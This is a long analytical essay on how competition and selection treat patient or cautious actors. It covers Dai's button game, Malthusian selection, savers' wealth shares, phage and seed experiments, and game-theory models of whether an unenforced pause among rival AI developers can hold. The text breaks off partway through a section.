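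In 2026 Wei Dai devised a game in which one side gives way although nobody makes a threat. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and joint ruin at 0, but the other's victory is worth 2 to A and nothing to B. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same choices. If both pass, a fair coin decides the winner.

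To solve the game, start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press if it gets the chance. A can foresee this:

| A's choice | Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% A wins, 40% ruin | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass | B presses: 60% B wins, 40% ruin | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

A surrenders. It has the same button as B, with the same odds, but pressing it would risk losing an outcome that A considers fairly good. If both players valued the other's victory at 0, A would press.

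An agreement to remove the button would not help A either, because B would refuse it. Without the button, A could expect 2.5 from the coin toss, but B's value would fall from 3 to 1.5. The player who cares more about avoiding disaster therefore loses every time, even though nobody takes the dangerous step and nothing is wasted.

With the other values unchanged, A surrenders only if pressing the button carries a risk of ruin between one third and one half. Below one third, A prefers pressing the button to surrendering. Above one half, the button is too dangerous even for B, so both players pass and leave the result to the coin. Dai's game shows that caution can be a handicap, but not that the cautious side usually gives in.

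People who keep their options open are likely to be in A's position. Anyone unsure about what is ultimately valuable must allow that a rival's plans may turn out to be good, and so has a reason to prefer the rival's victory to ruin. A rival who is certain of its own goals may see its opponent's victory as no better than ruin.

### Is the final prize fixed?

Dai offered the game as an objection to Taylor's premise that one player's gain is always another's loss. He thought the premise was obviously false of the world, and of technological races in particular. Ryan Greenblatt replied that it is mostly accurate for people who care mainly about the very long run, provided AI alignment is almost completely solved. Such people care about their share of the universe's resources, and the total is nearly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the state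 of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. He also accepted that copying a rival might require unpleasant measures, such as living in a sealed bunker with little exposure to outside ideas.

Dai answered that a race could burn much of the total resources, that wars could destroy more, and that one side could gain by threatening war even if none took place. He added that the value of resources might grow faster than their quantity if a civilization used black holes to dispose of the disorder that computing produces. A black hole's capacity for disorder grows with the square of its mass, so two owners with half the matter each would together have only half the capacity of a single owner of everything.

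Greenblatt's reply is reasonable about resources, because a race for space would probably consume a small share of the total unless several uncertain conditions all held. It is less convincing about threats, because a fixed total of resources does not help a careful party if its rival is willing to risk destroying those resources. The reply also applies only once alignment is solved, so it leaves out the earlier period, when some of the most important choices about risk may arise.

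Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to start from, with each failure then treated as a separate risk. One participant in the discussion with Dai defended this use and counted only two of the eleven failures as cases where the prize is not fixed. The assumption is useful as a list of things to check, but it is unreliable as a general guarantee that patient people will keep their share, because several of the failures especially affect people who have not made up their minds.

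### Which kinds of waiting can a competitor afford?

The easiest way to wait while still competing is to hold resources and postpone their final use, because the holder can invest, expand and arm like anyone else. The main requirements are that defence takes few resources, that the holder's agents stay loyal, and that nobody can manipulate the holder before the decision.

Leaving places untouched is much harder. A rival can take an unclaimed place, and a guarded reserve adds nothing to its owner's growth. Suppose that two owners start with equal holdings and can earn 5% a year on what they use, but one always leaves a tenth of its holdings idle. That owner grows by 4.5% a year instead of 5%. It has 91% as much as its rival after 20 years, but only 38% as much after 200. By Shulman's reasoning, such an owner should create its reserves late, in places that can no longer affect the outcome.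 That would save the last regions to be settled, but it would not protect a forest or a planet near where settlement began.

Whether a group can refuse a risky technology and stay competitive depends on who would suffer from an accident. If the danger threatens only the user, cautious groups may outlast reckless ones. But if a technology doubles its user's growth and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a group that refuses it while a rival adopts it still faces the 10% risk and falls behind in the other 90% of cases. Dai gave a milder example from his own life. He had failed to copy those who invested in AI companies, and he thought they had made the world more dangerous.

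However, Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something dangerous, so it need not copy them. Refusing to do it can then last as a rule for everyone, even where it would fail as the policy of one group.

Reflection need not slow anyone down if AI systems can do the competing, but stopping everything until the reflection is complete could. A group without rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a year. But if two equal groups with mature technology plan to leave the same star, the one that waits a year could lose every destination that both of them want.

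The long reflection that Ord and MacAskill describe comes before people spread to the stars. In Shulman's version, people would send probes first and reflect while the probes travelled. They could still choose what to do with the stars they reached, but they could no longer choose whether to go. They would also have to make some moral decisions before they finished reflecting, including which machines to trust with the work and how much harm to accept along the way.

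## Does selection favour the impatient?

A patient group can keep up with its rivals by copying them, but only if it notices what they are doing and decides to respond. Selection can change a population without anyone noticing or responding. Over enough generations, it could leave only people who postpone nothing or only people who postpone almost everything, even if no individual ever changed a habit. The literature contains support for both outcomes. Writers on the distant future, following Thomas Malthus, expect competition to remove whatever does not help its owner survive and multiply. Economists who study selection among preferences find that the survivors are people who save.

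### How a surplus disappears

Average income rises only while total output grows faster than population. Malthus argued in 1798 that this could not last. If people have more children whenever their income allows, extra output soon supports a larger population instead of a richer one, and income falls until parents can only just replace themselves. In Malthusian competition, a population grows until its members have almost nothing beyond what they need to survive and reproduce.

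Living standards have risen for two centuries. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, attributes this to two limits on population growth: most people want far fewer children than they could support, and humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and a child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

Selection weakens the first brake, because children often inherit a preference for large families through their genes or their upbringing. Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, points to the Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as groups that grow much faster than their neighbours. A group that starts as one person in a thousand, grows 2% a year faster than everyone else and keeps its habits will make up half of the population in about 350 years, even though nearly everyone at the start wanted small families.

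Output cannot outpace such groups forever. Hanson calculates that income doubling only once a century would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. At that rate, output would reach 10^70 times its present level in about 23,000 years.

Technology could remove the second brake. Bostrom considers "uploads", human minds that run as software. An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly. Suppose uploads double in number every month while output doubles every year, which is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If average income starts at 1,000 times the subsistence level, it will fall to that level in about eleven months. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

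Hanson allows that strong central controls could prevent this outcome. A reader who commented on his essay expected such controls to be common, because rulers will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems. Some regions of space might then be crowded and poor while others stayed rich. Bostrom had already considered such local limits, and thought that selection would then act between regions, so that those that limited their growth would lose ground to those that did not. His argument assumes that a fast-growing region can take over what a slower one holds, or at least everything that neither holds yet.

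### What competition removes

Near subsistence, spending on anything else leaves less for reproduction. Suppose two equally large groups of uploads earn the same income. One spends all of it on making copies of themselves, while the other spends 95% on copies and 5% on music. In each round, the musicians' growth factor is 0.95 times that of the others. After 100 rounds there are 169 non-musicians for every musician, even though nobody has attacked the musicians or persuaded them to stop playing.

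Bostrom describes two ways this process could end badly. In one, the most successful workers do nothing but repetitive work, and humour, love, sport and art become rare or disappear. In the other, uploads hire specialist software for tasks they once did themselves, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking fall behind. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom uses these scenarios to challenge the belief that evolution, which produced minds and culture, will keep producing things people value. He does not predict either outcome.

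Play and art might survive as signals. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and people may show their abilities by writing poetry or throwing parties. Bostrom gives several reasons not to rely on this. Much animal display serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Future agents could also hire auditors to inspect them directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. And some costly signals have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed in potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying their wealth.

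A group can lose this sort of competition by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of the world's wealth falls towards zero. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners consume resources that the group could have put to better use.

Hanson disagrees about how bad life near subsistence would be, and expects people there to be "basically happy". But options would disappear even if he is right. People with nothing to spare cannot leave a forest standing while they decide how to use it. They may also no longer care about the alternatives, because the competition that made them poor will have changed what they want.

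The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this danger "value erosion". His paper *AI Governance* (2020) starts from a race to build advanced AI, in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. He then extends the argument to anything of value whose protection reduces competitive performance, because competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. Possible present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. In the long run, competition could help countries, companies or AI systems with bad values to spread, and those values could become practically impossible to reverse.

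Dafoe (2022), a later handbook chapter also titled *AI Governance*, answers the common objection that competition does not seem to erode what matters, since centuries of technological and military competition have been followed by better lives for most people. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after people took up farming. He suggests that it improved after the Industrial Revolution because machines made human labour more productive, and that modern states became strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaced workers and reduced governments' need for public support, competition might no longer favour treating citizens well. This is a reason not to rely on the trend of the past two centuries, though it does not establish which values would do well if human labour were worth little.

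### The spread of farming

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. The term excludes compromises that leave every party partly dissatisfied, and competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election.

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so they supported larger populations and tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake,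 because nobody chose it for humanity, and no one at the time could have coordinated such a choice.

The evidence for this account is incomplete, and Assadi calls the account only a plausible reading. It relies partly on a 1991 genetic study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, which supports the view that farming spread through Europe because farmers themselves moved. Such evidence can show that farming populations expanded, but not that hunter-gatherers resisted them. Some hunter-gatherers may have taken up farming willingly because a few planted crops made the next winter safer, with crowding and disease harming their descendants only generations later. This would also fit the definition of an evolutionary future, since nobody chose the final result, but force would have played a smaller part.

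It is also hard to know whether people would have chosen farming. Poor health is a reason to reject it, but someone who wanted many descendants might have accepted it. The example shows convincingly that a way of life can spread across the world without anyone deciding that it should, but it is weaker evidence that almost everyone would have voted against farming.

The farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers had to be patient. They set aside grain that their families could have eaten, sowed it and waited months for the harvest. Hunter-gatherers were at a disadvantage because they used land lightly and could not keep denser populations out of it. They kept their way of life where farmers could not reach them. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live by hunting and gathering.

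The sea gave Japan similar protection while it held back from making guns, until foreign ships became powerful enough to threaten it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how Japan's Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. The policy lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853 an American naval officer, Commodore Perry, arrived with steamships and showed what his cannon could do to the shore. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe would never have had so much time.

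Many modern practices look like competitive handicaps. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Such practices may survive because technology changes too quickly for selection to remove them. Suppose that 1% of countries or firms use a method that makes them grow 1% a year faster than the rest. If conditions stay the same, they will make up half of the total after about 460 years, but if a new technology makes the method useless after 50 years, their share will still be below 2%. Assadi concludes that selection could become stronger again if technological progress slows or stops.

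### Why savers come to own more

Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. One keeps 95% of its wealth in each period and spends the rest, while the other keeps 90%. After 100 periods, the ratio of their wealth is

(0.95 ÷ 0.90)^100 ≈ 223.

The return doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies both fortunes equally. The thriftier family now owns 99.6% of their combined wealth. Even if it had started alongside a thousand spender families, each as wealthy as itself, it would own half of the total wealth after about 128 periods. The spenders could prevent this only by finding investments that grew about 5.6% more in every period.

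Selection works whether or not anyone understands it. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that firms survive by actually making profits, whatever reasoning or motives led to them. Economists have often used this idea to argue that markets favour people with accurate beliefs, since those who predict badly lose money to those who predict well.

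Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, report that that argument holds if people can trade against every possible risk, are equally patient, and live in an economy where total consumption stays within limits. It can fail if some risks have no market, if consumption grows too fast, or if patience and beliefs are correlated. The last case is the most important here, because patience can make up for bad predictions. Suppose that the 95% savers above predict badly and earn 4%, while the 90% savers earn 8%. The first group's wealth changes by a factor of 0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988 each period and the second group's by 0.90 × 1.08 = 0.972, so the bad forecasters still come to own nearly everything.

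Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, found a similar result for populations that breed up to the limit of their environment. In equilibrium, the people who remain act as if they were maximizing the welfare of all generations, counting a distant descendant's welfare as much as their own. They save at the "golden rule" level, which allows the highest consumption that every generation can sustain.

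A population with no surplus is this patient because it is not growing. In a population growing at 2% a year, a child born now will have about 2.7 times as many descendants as a child born 50 years later, because the first child's line has more time to multiply. Selection then favours having children early, even if this does some harm to later generations. In a population that has stopped growing, an extra surviving child adds the same amount to a lineage's future share whenever it is born, so a lineage gains nothing by enriching the present generation to the detriment of a later one.

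Sexual reproduction is one reason selection can favour impatience. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a resource has to do twice as much good for the child as for the parent before selection favours passing it on. Over a generation of 30 years, that is equivalent to discounting the future by about 2.3% a year. An uploaded mind that made exact copies of itself would not have this reason for impatience.

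Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that in Hansson and Stuart's model, harsh surroundings favour people who work hard and save. The population is then sparse, with a lot of capital per person. Collins adds that Hansson and Stuart offer this as a possible explanation of how humans escaped the Malthusian state. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, had recommended their paper to anyone who wondered whether future generations would want what people want today.

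Malthusian selection can produce people who are both poor and extremely patient, like Hanson's frontier colonists. It removes spending on anything other than growth, however long the growth takes.

This kind of patience has a serious drawback for anyone saving in order to decide later. If a third family keeps 100% of its wealth, it will be 169 times as rich as the 95% savers after 100 periods. As long as the competition continues, families that never use their wealth overtake those that do, so a family that starts spending its savings begins to fall behind. An option is worth having only if its owner can eventually use it. Savers can do that safely once the competition is over, or once rivals can no longer take their savings.

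### Separate pots and shared ones

Now suppose that the first two families share a single pot. In each period, one takes 5% of what is there and the other takes 10%, so the second family always gets twice as much as the first. The first family's restraint leaves more in the pot, but most of the benefit goes to the second family.

| | Separate pots | Shared pot |
|---|---|---|
| Who spends more at first | the 10% family | the 10% family |
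| Who spends more after 13 periods | the 5% family | the 10% family |
| Who benefits from what the 5% family leaves | the 5% family | mostly the 10% family |

Suppose families use a resource to raise children, who inherit their parents' habits of saving or spending. Thrifty people eventually predominate if each family has its own supply, but spenders do if all families draw on the same one. Selection works against restraint that leaves a resource to others, and can favour people who postpone using what they securely hold. Writers who expect competition to destroy patience usually have shared resources in mind, whereas the economic models assume that nobody can steal.

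### Viruses that hold back

Biologists tested this idea by growing the bacterium *E. coli* with T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), in a large network of small populations and varying how migrants moved between them. When migrants could go anywhere in the network, "rapacious" phages that exploited their hosts quickly evolved. When migrants could only travel locally, "prudent" phages dominated. The prudent phages were more productive on their own, but rapacious ones displaced them wherever the two shared hosts.

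Some invented figures show how both results are possible. Suppose that a population with only prudent phages produces 100 new phages, and one with only rapacious phages produces 40. If both types are present, the rapacious phages produce 35 and the prudent ones 5. Under wide migration, nearly every population contains both types, so the rapacious phages gain a sevenfold advantage in each round. If *m* is the share of each type's populations that also contain the other type, the prudent phages do better when

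100(1 − *m*) + 5*m* > 40(1 − *m*) + 35*m*,

which means that *m* must be below two thirds. Restraint does not need perfect protection. With these figures, it spreads even if rivals invade half of the populations.

*Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that fast phages win in a well-mixed population because they use up the hosts first. If phages stay close to their relatives, slower ones let the bacteria multiply before exploiting them, and their descendants have more bacteria to infect. But this separation has to be renewed often, for example by phages dispersing and founding new populations. Otherwise, selfish mutants have time to take over from within.

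Theory and other experiments mostly agree. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, most models predict that parasites will do less harm to their hosts if movement is restricted. Harmful parasites use up the uninfected hosts around them, and their whole cluster may then die out before it reaches new ones. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* describes two experiments that fit this prediction. In one, spatial structure slowed the spread of a more harmful variant of another phage. In the other, biologists restricted the movement of virus-infected insect larvae to different degrees, and the virus became less infectious the less the larvae moved.

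*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* provides evidence on the other side. The study used a phage that has to kill its host to spread. By breeding it for 300 generations in two kinds of conditions, the researchers had produced one type that killed quickly when several phages infected the same cell, and another that killed more slowly but passed on more offspring to new hosts. When the types competed in 24 groups of 12 wells for about 20 generations, the fast killers could do better even though the population was divided.

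One possible reason is that phages could still compete inside the same cell, even though walls separated the wells. Each well started with about a million phages for every bacterium, so several phages would often have shared a cell. The cell was then an open-access resource, and a phage that waited inside it could lose everything to a faster one. Developers in Vancouver had a similar problem, because they competed for the same future buyers even though they owned their own sites.

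The setup of Ochocki and Miller's bean beetle experiment favoured haste, because the dishes ahead were empty and the first beetles to arrive could breed there without competition. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what would happen among owners who could keep others out.

### Seeds that wait

Annual plants in deserts grow, produce seeds and die within a single season. Many of their seeds do not sprout at the first opportunity but stay dormant in the soil, sometimes for years. This looks wasteful, because a dormant seed produces nothing and may die. Suppose that a seed that sprouts leaves five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, that good and bad years are equally likely, and that 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. The number of seeds then changes by the following factors:

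| Share of seeds that sprout each year | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | One good and one bad year together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 4.58 | 0.08 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 2.48 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The plant whose seeds all sprout has the highest average growth but dies out in the first bad year. Growth over many years is the product of the yearly growth factors, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. With these figures, the most successful plant keeps about 60% of its seeds in the ground.

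The same arithmetic applies to investors. *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* summarises a 1992 model by Blume and Easley in which traders save at fixed rates and compete through their choice of investments. The rule that survives best in the long run maximises the expected logarithm of growth, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. Traders who stake everything on the most profitable bet grow rich faster for a while and then lose it all.

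Even a temporary lead can be important. Over five good years in a row, the numbers of the plant whose seeds all sprout grow about 33-fold relative to those of the plant that holds back 60%. If it could permanently take over the ground in that time, the dormant seeds would have nowhere to grow later. Dormant seeds also have to survive until they sprout. If animals ate so many that only 10% lasted the year, the plant that holds seeds back would die out whatever share of its seeds sprouted.

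This kind of dormancy is insurance and involves no learning, since the seeds that sprout are no better informed than the others. If seeds could detect a good year in advance, all of them would sprout in good years and none in bad ones, and their number would grow by a factor of 5 × 0.8 = 4 over each pair of years instead of 1.19. Some desert seeds sprout mainly after heavy rain, which gives them part of this advantage. Selection can therefore favour both keeping an option open and using information to decide when to exercise it.

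### Agents that plan and bargain

Unlike phages, people can anticipate rivals, so they may adapt before selection has had time to act. Bostrom notes that a society that expected to lose ground because of its leisure might give up some of that leisure in advance. Dafoe makes the same point by comparison with aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones instead of building one aircraft after another to see which crash. Rulers and managers similarly imagine what competition would do to them and adjust. This makes the pressure harder to observe, because historians may find few wars even where leaders talk constantly about national strength. Leaders can also respond to a threat that does not exist, in which case better information could help them hold back.

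Alliances could also protect less efficient agents. When two kinds of animal compete for the same food, biologists expect the less efficient kind to die out. Bostrom doubts that this would happen in a war between agents who care only about growth and agents who care about other things too, because the two kinds would probably not line up on opposite sides. Several coalitions would compete for supporters, and the winning one would include some of the less efficient agents. If advanced agents could prove that their loyalty was permanent, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds, the winners could never turn on these members. Bostrom calls this a costly and dangerous way to reach security. It also depends on a technology for permanent promises that nobody has built, and on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone.

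Error-checking could keep copies of uploads accurate, as it could for Wiley's probes, but Bostrom doesn't think this would stop selection. Minds can also change by learning, adding abilities or absorbing new ideas, and a society could prevent all such change only by never developing. Even without such change, some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure.

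Imperfect inheritance can also weaken selection for patience. The 95% savers came to own almost everything because their wealth stayed with people who saved at the same rate. Suppose that in each period, 6% of their wealth passes to heirs who save only 90%. Before returns, the wealth held by 95% savers then changes by a factor of 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893, which is less than the spenders' 0.90. Their share of total wealth shrinks even though each of them still saves more than anyone else. A family's habits probably change at least this much over a few generations, so models that assume fixed saving rates are likely to overstate how quickly patient people take over.

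The market models also assume that property law keeps each agent's savings separate, but people have to build that protection. Bostrom doubts that it would hold up if agents who cared only about growth became powerful. They could rob the others openly or influence governments to change the law in their favour. Even perfect enforcement would not cover resources in space that nobody owns yet. Efforts to preserve agents who value more than growth also face a free-rider problem. A million people may all want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each sees that one contribution would hardly matter, so none contributes.

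People, unlike phages or seeds, can sometimes divide a shared resource into separate shares. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future. Hanson also thinks that a few choices about coordination in the present era could permanently change later generations' options. Such choices are easier for people who have a surplus, because they can do without an advantage while they negotiate. Bostrom warns that if uploads could copy themselves freely, the return to subsistence could be almost instantaneous, leaving very little time to agree on limits.

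## Would a pause among rival AI developers hold without enforcement?

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are competing to build AI that can do most of what people can do, and eventually much more. They could agree to stop until researchers understand the dangers better, but nobody can yet force all of them to keep such an agreement. An unenforced pause would last only if each party preferred to keep pausing as long as the others did. Writers who disagree about whether AI developers have that preference usually debate which of two games from game theory describes the developers' situation.

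### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two earlier examples, the canners who share a river and the two firms that compete for one project, have the following payoffs:

| Payoff to one party | Canners | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 22.5 |
| It goes ahead while the other holds back | 14 | 20 |
| Both go ahead | 4 | 10 |
| It holds back while the other goes ahead | 2 | 0 |

The canners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by going ahead, whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if both had held back. The name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately and each gains by betraying the other.

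The firms are in a stag hunt. Each does best by matching the other, and both would rather hold back together than go ahead together. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

An agreement to hold back needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, because each party gains by breaking it, whereas in a stag hunt a party that trusts the others has no reason to break it. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that global competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race, because countries can gain more by cooperating on policy, governance and trade. However, countries could cooperate on all of these and still refuse to stop building AI, because their willingness to stop depends on how they weigh the potential gains against the danger.

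### The case that nobody can afford to stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty on AI safety would be extremely unstable. If the United States and China both took advanced AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. Either could break the treaty and rush to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and each would fear that the other was about to.

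Hunter Ash added a second argument in a 2026 social media post. Nuclear deterrence is possible because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. Ash thinks that, in the view of people who fear AI, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that kept its promise to pause would then have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence that worked. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

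Ash claims that no one can hold superintelligence while postponing its use, as the owner of a nuclear arsenal can. That is too strong for present systems, because companies use some models internally without releasing them, a gap that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take into account in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a system that its makers could not control might be dangerous before its release. Ash may therefore be right about the systems that matter most.

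### How dangerous does AI have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay whose author teaches philosophy, quotes both arguments and answers them with a small model. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *p*, and the resulting catastrophe harms each side by *D*. If both build, they are equally likely to win.

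Nothing changes if both pause, so a mutual pause is worth 0. A side that builds alone can expect

(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

If both build, the possible win and the possible loss cancel out, which leaves −*pD*. A side that pauses while its rival builds can expect −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, the payoffs are as follows:

| Payoff to one side | Danger of 5% | Danger of 20% |
|---|---|---|
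| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds while the other pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses while the other builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt. The switch comes where building alone stops being better than a mutual pause, so the pause is an equilibrium when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

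The essay answers Ash with a model in which a country holds back because its own AI might destroy it, rather than because a rival would retaliate, as in a nuclear standoff. Above the threshold, a secret project is a bad bet even for a side that would get away with it. Aschenbrenner worried that a treaty would be easy to break, but in this model that matters only if one side expects the other to break it.

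The researcher Katja Grace had made a similar objection for years. In *Time* in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everybody. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) adds that people can race without good reason. She describes several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, none of them knowing whether its horse contains treasure or enemy soldiers.

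In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that people often coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. Grace also lists technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value. Few countries pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though no explicit agreement seems to be the reason. These cases show that people sometimes resist commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that forgoes human cloning does not expect a rival that pursues it to become dominant within a few years.

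Other models contain the same switch. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Let *A* be the payoff to whichever arrives first, *B* the payoff to the other, and *x* the chance that a country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the shared cost of accelerating exceeds

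(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With payoffs of 100 and 20 and a 30% chance for the slower country, the cost must exceed 16.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make this rivalry worse, while catastrophic risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also count against it. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race might provoke a great-power war as well as a loss of control. They call this situation a trust dilemma.

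### How sure must each side be of the other?

The threshold shows when a pause can last, but each side must also expect the other to keep it. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *p*)*W* ÷ (*pD*).

When the danger is 20% and *D* = 9*W*, a side should pause if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will pause. When the danger is 12%, it needs to be 81% sure. At exactly 10%, it would be indifferent between pausing and continuing even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

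The essay stresses that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. That is true, because nobody loses the race in either of the two outcomes that the threshold compares. But the fear of losing does raise the confidence that each side needs. Suppose that defeat costs 50 instead of 10:

| Danger | Confidence needed if losing costs 10 | Confidence needed if losing costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
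| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Aschenbrenner's warning about permanent defeat therefore still counts against an agreement, although it does not turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts the danger at 20% and is 60% sure its rival will pause would itself pause in the first case and build in the second.

Each side also has to consider what its rival expects. If the danger were 20% and China's leaders thought the United States was only 30% likely to pause, they would build, even if they wanted a mutual pause. American leaders who knew this would build too. A stag hunt can therefore end in a race even when both sides would prefer a mutual pause and neither is mistaken about the technology.

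### What a pause could teach

So far the pause has been worth nothing in itself. Suppose instead that both sides learn something worth *V* to each of them, but only if both pause. Building alone must now beat *V*, so the threshold falls to

(*W* − *V*) ÷ (*W* + *D*).

If *V* is half of *W*, and *D* is still nine times *W*, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. The confidence each side needs also falls, from 81% to 56% at a danger of 12%.

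This *V* is the option value of the earlier examples, but it is small in the essay's model. If a pause proved superintelligence to be safe, the two sides would then race for a prize that one could win only at the other's expense, and on average neither would gain anything. Learning that superintelligence is safe would be valuable only if both sides expected to benefit from it, for instance because they had agreed to share it.

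Progress on safety during a pause can also make the pause less stable. If research reduced the danger from 20% to 8%, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Building alone would be worth 2 and a mutual pause 0, though both sides would still lose by racing. With these figures and no further value in learning, an unenforced pause would last only until the danger fell to 10%, which is still an enormous risk.

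### Estimates that differ

The model assumes that both sides agree about the danger. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will build, and the first will do better by building too. The most optimistic party therefore decides whether the pause holds, which is an instance of the unilateralist's curse. If each of six developers independently has a 20% chance of judging the danger to be below the threshold, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%.

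Actual estimates are both above and below 10%. In the survey that Grace described in Time, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers said there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. According to the philosophy teacher's essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero.

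People can also agree about *p* and disagree about *D*. One reader of the essay noted that someone who expects a friendly superintelligence to cure ageing may see a delay as a death sentence. For such a person, winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. The author replied that few government officials think about life extension in this context, though heads of AI companies might. Grace similarly points out that most people hardly care whether Meta or Microsoft gets ahead, but researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune may care a great deal. The essay therefore concludes too quickly that the heads of the leading companies should already favour an agreement, because it infers their payoffs from public statements about risk.

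### A leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning.

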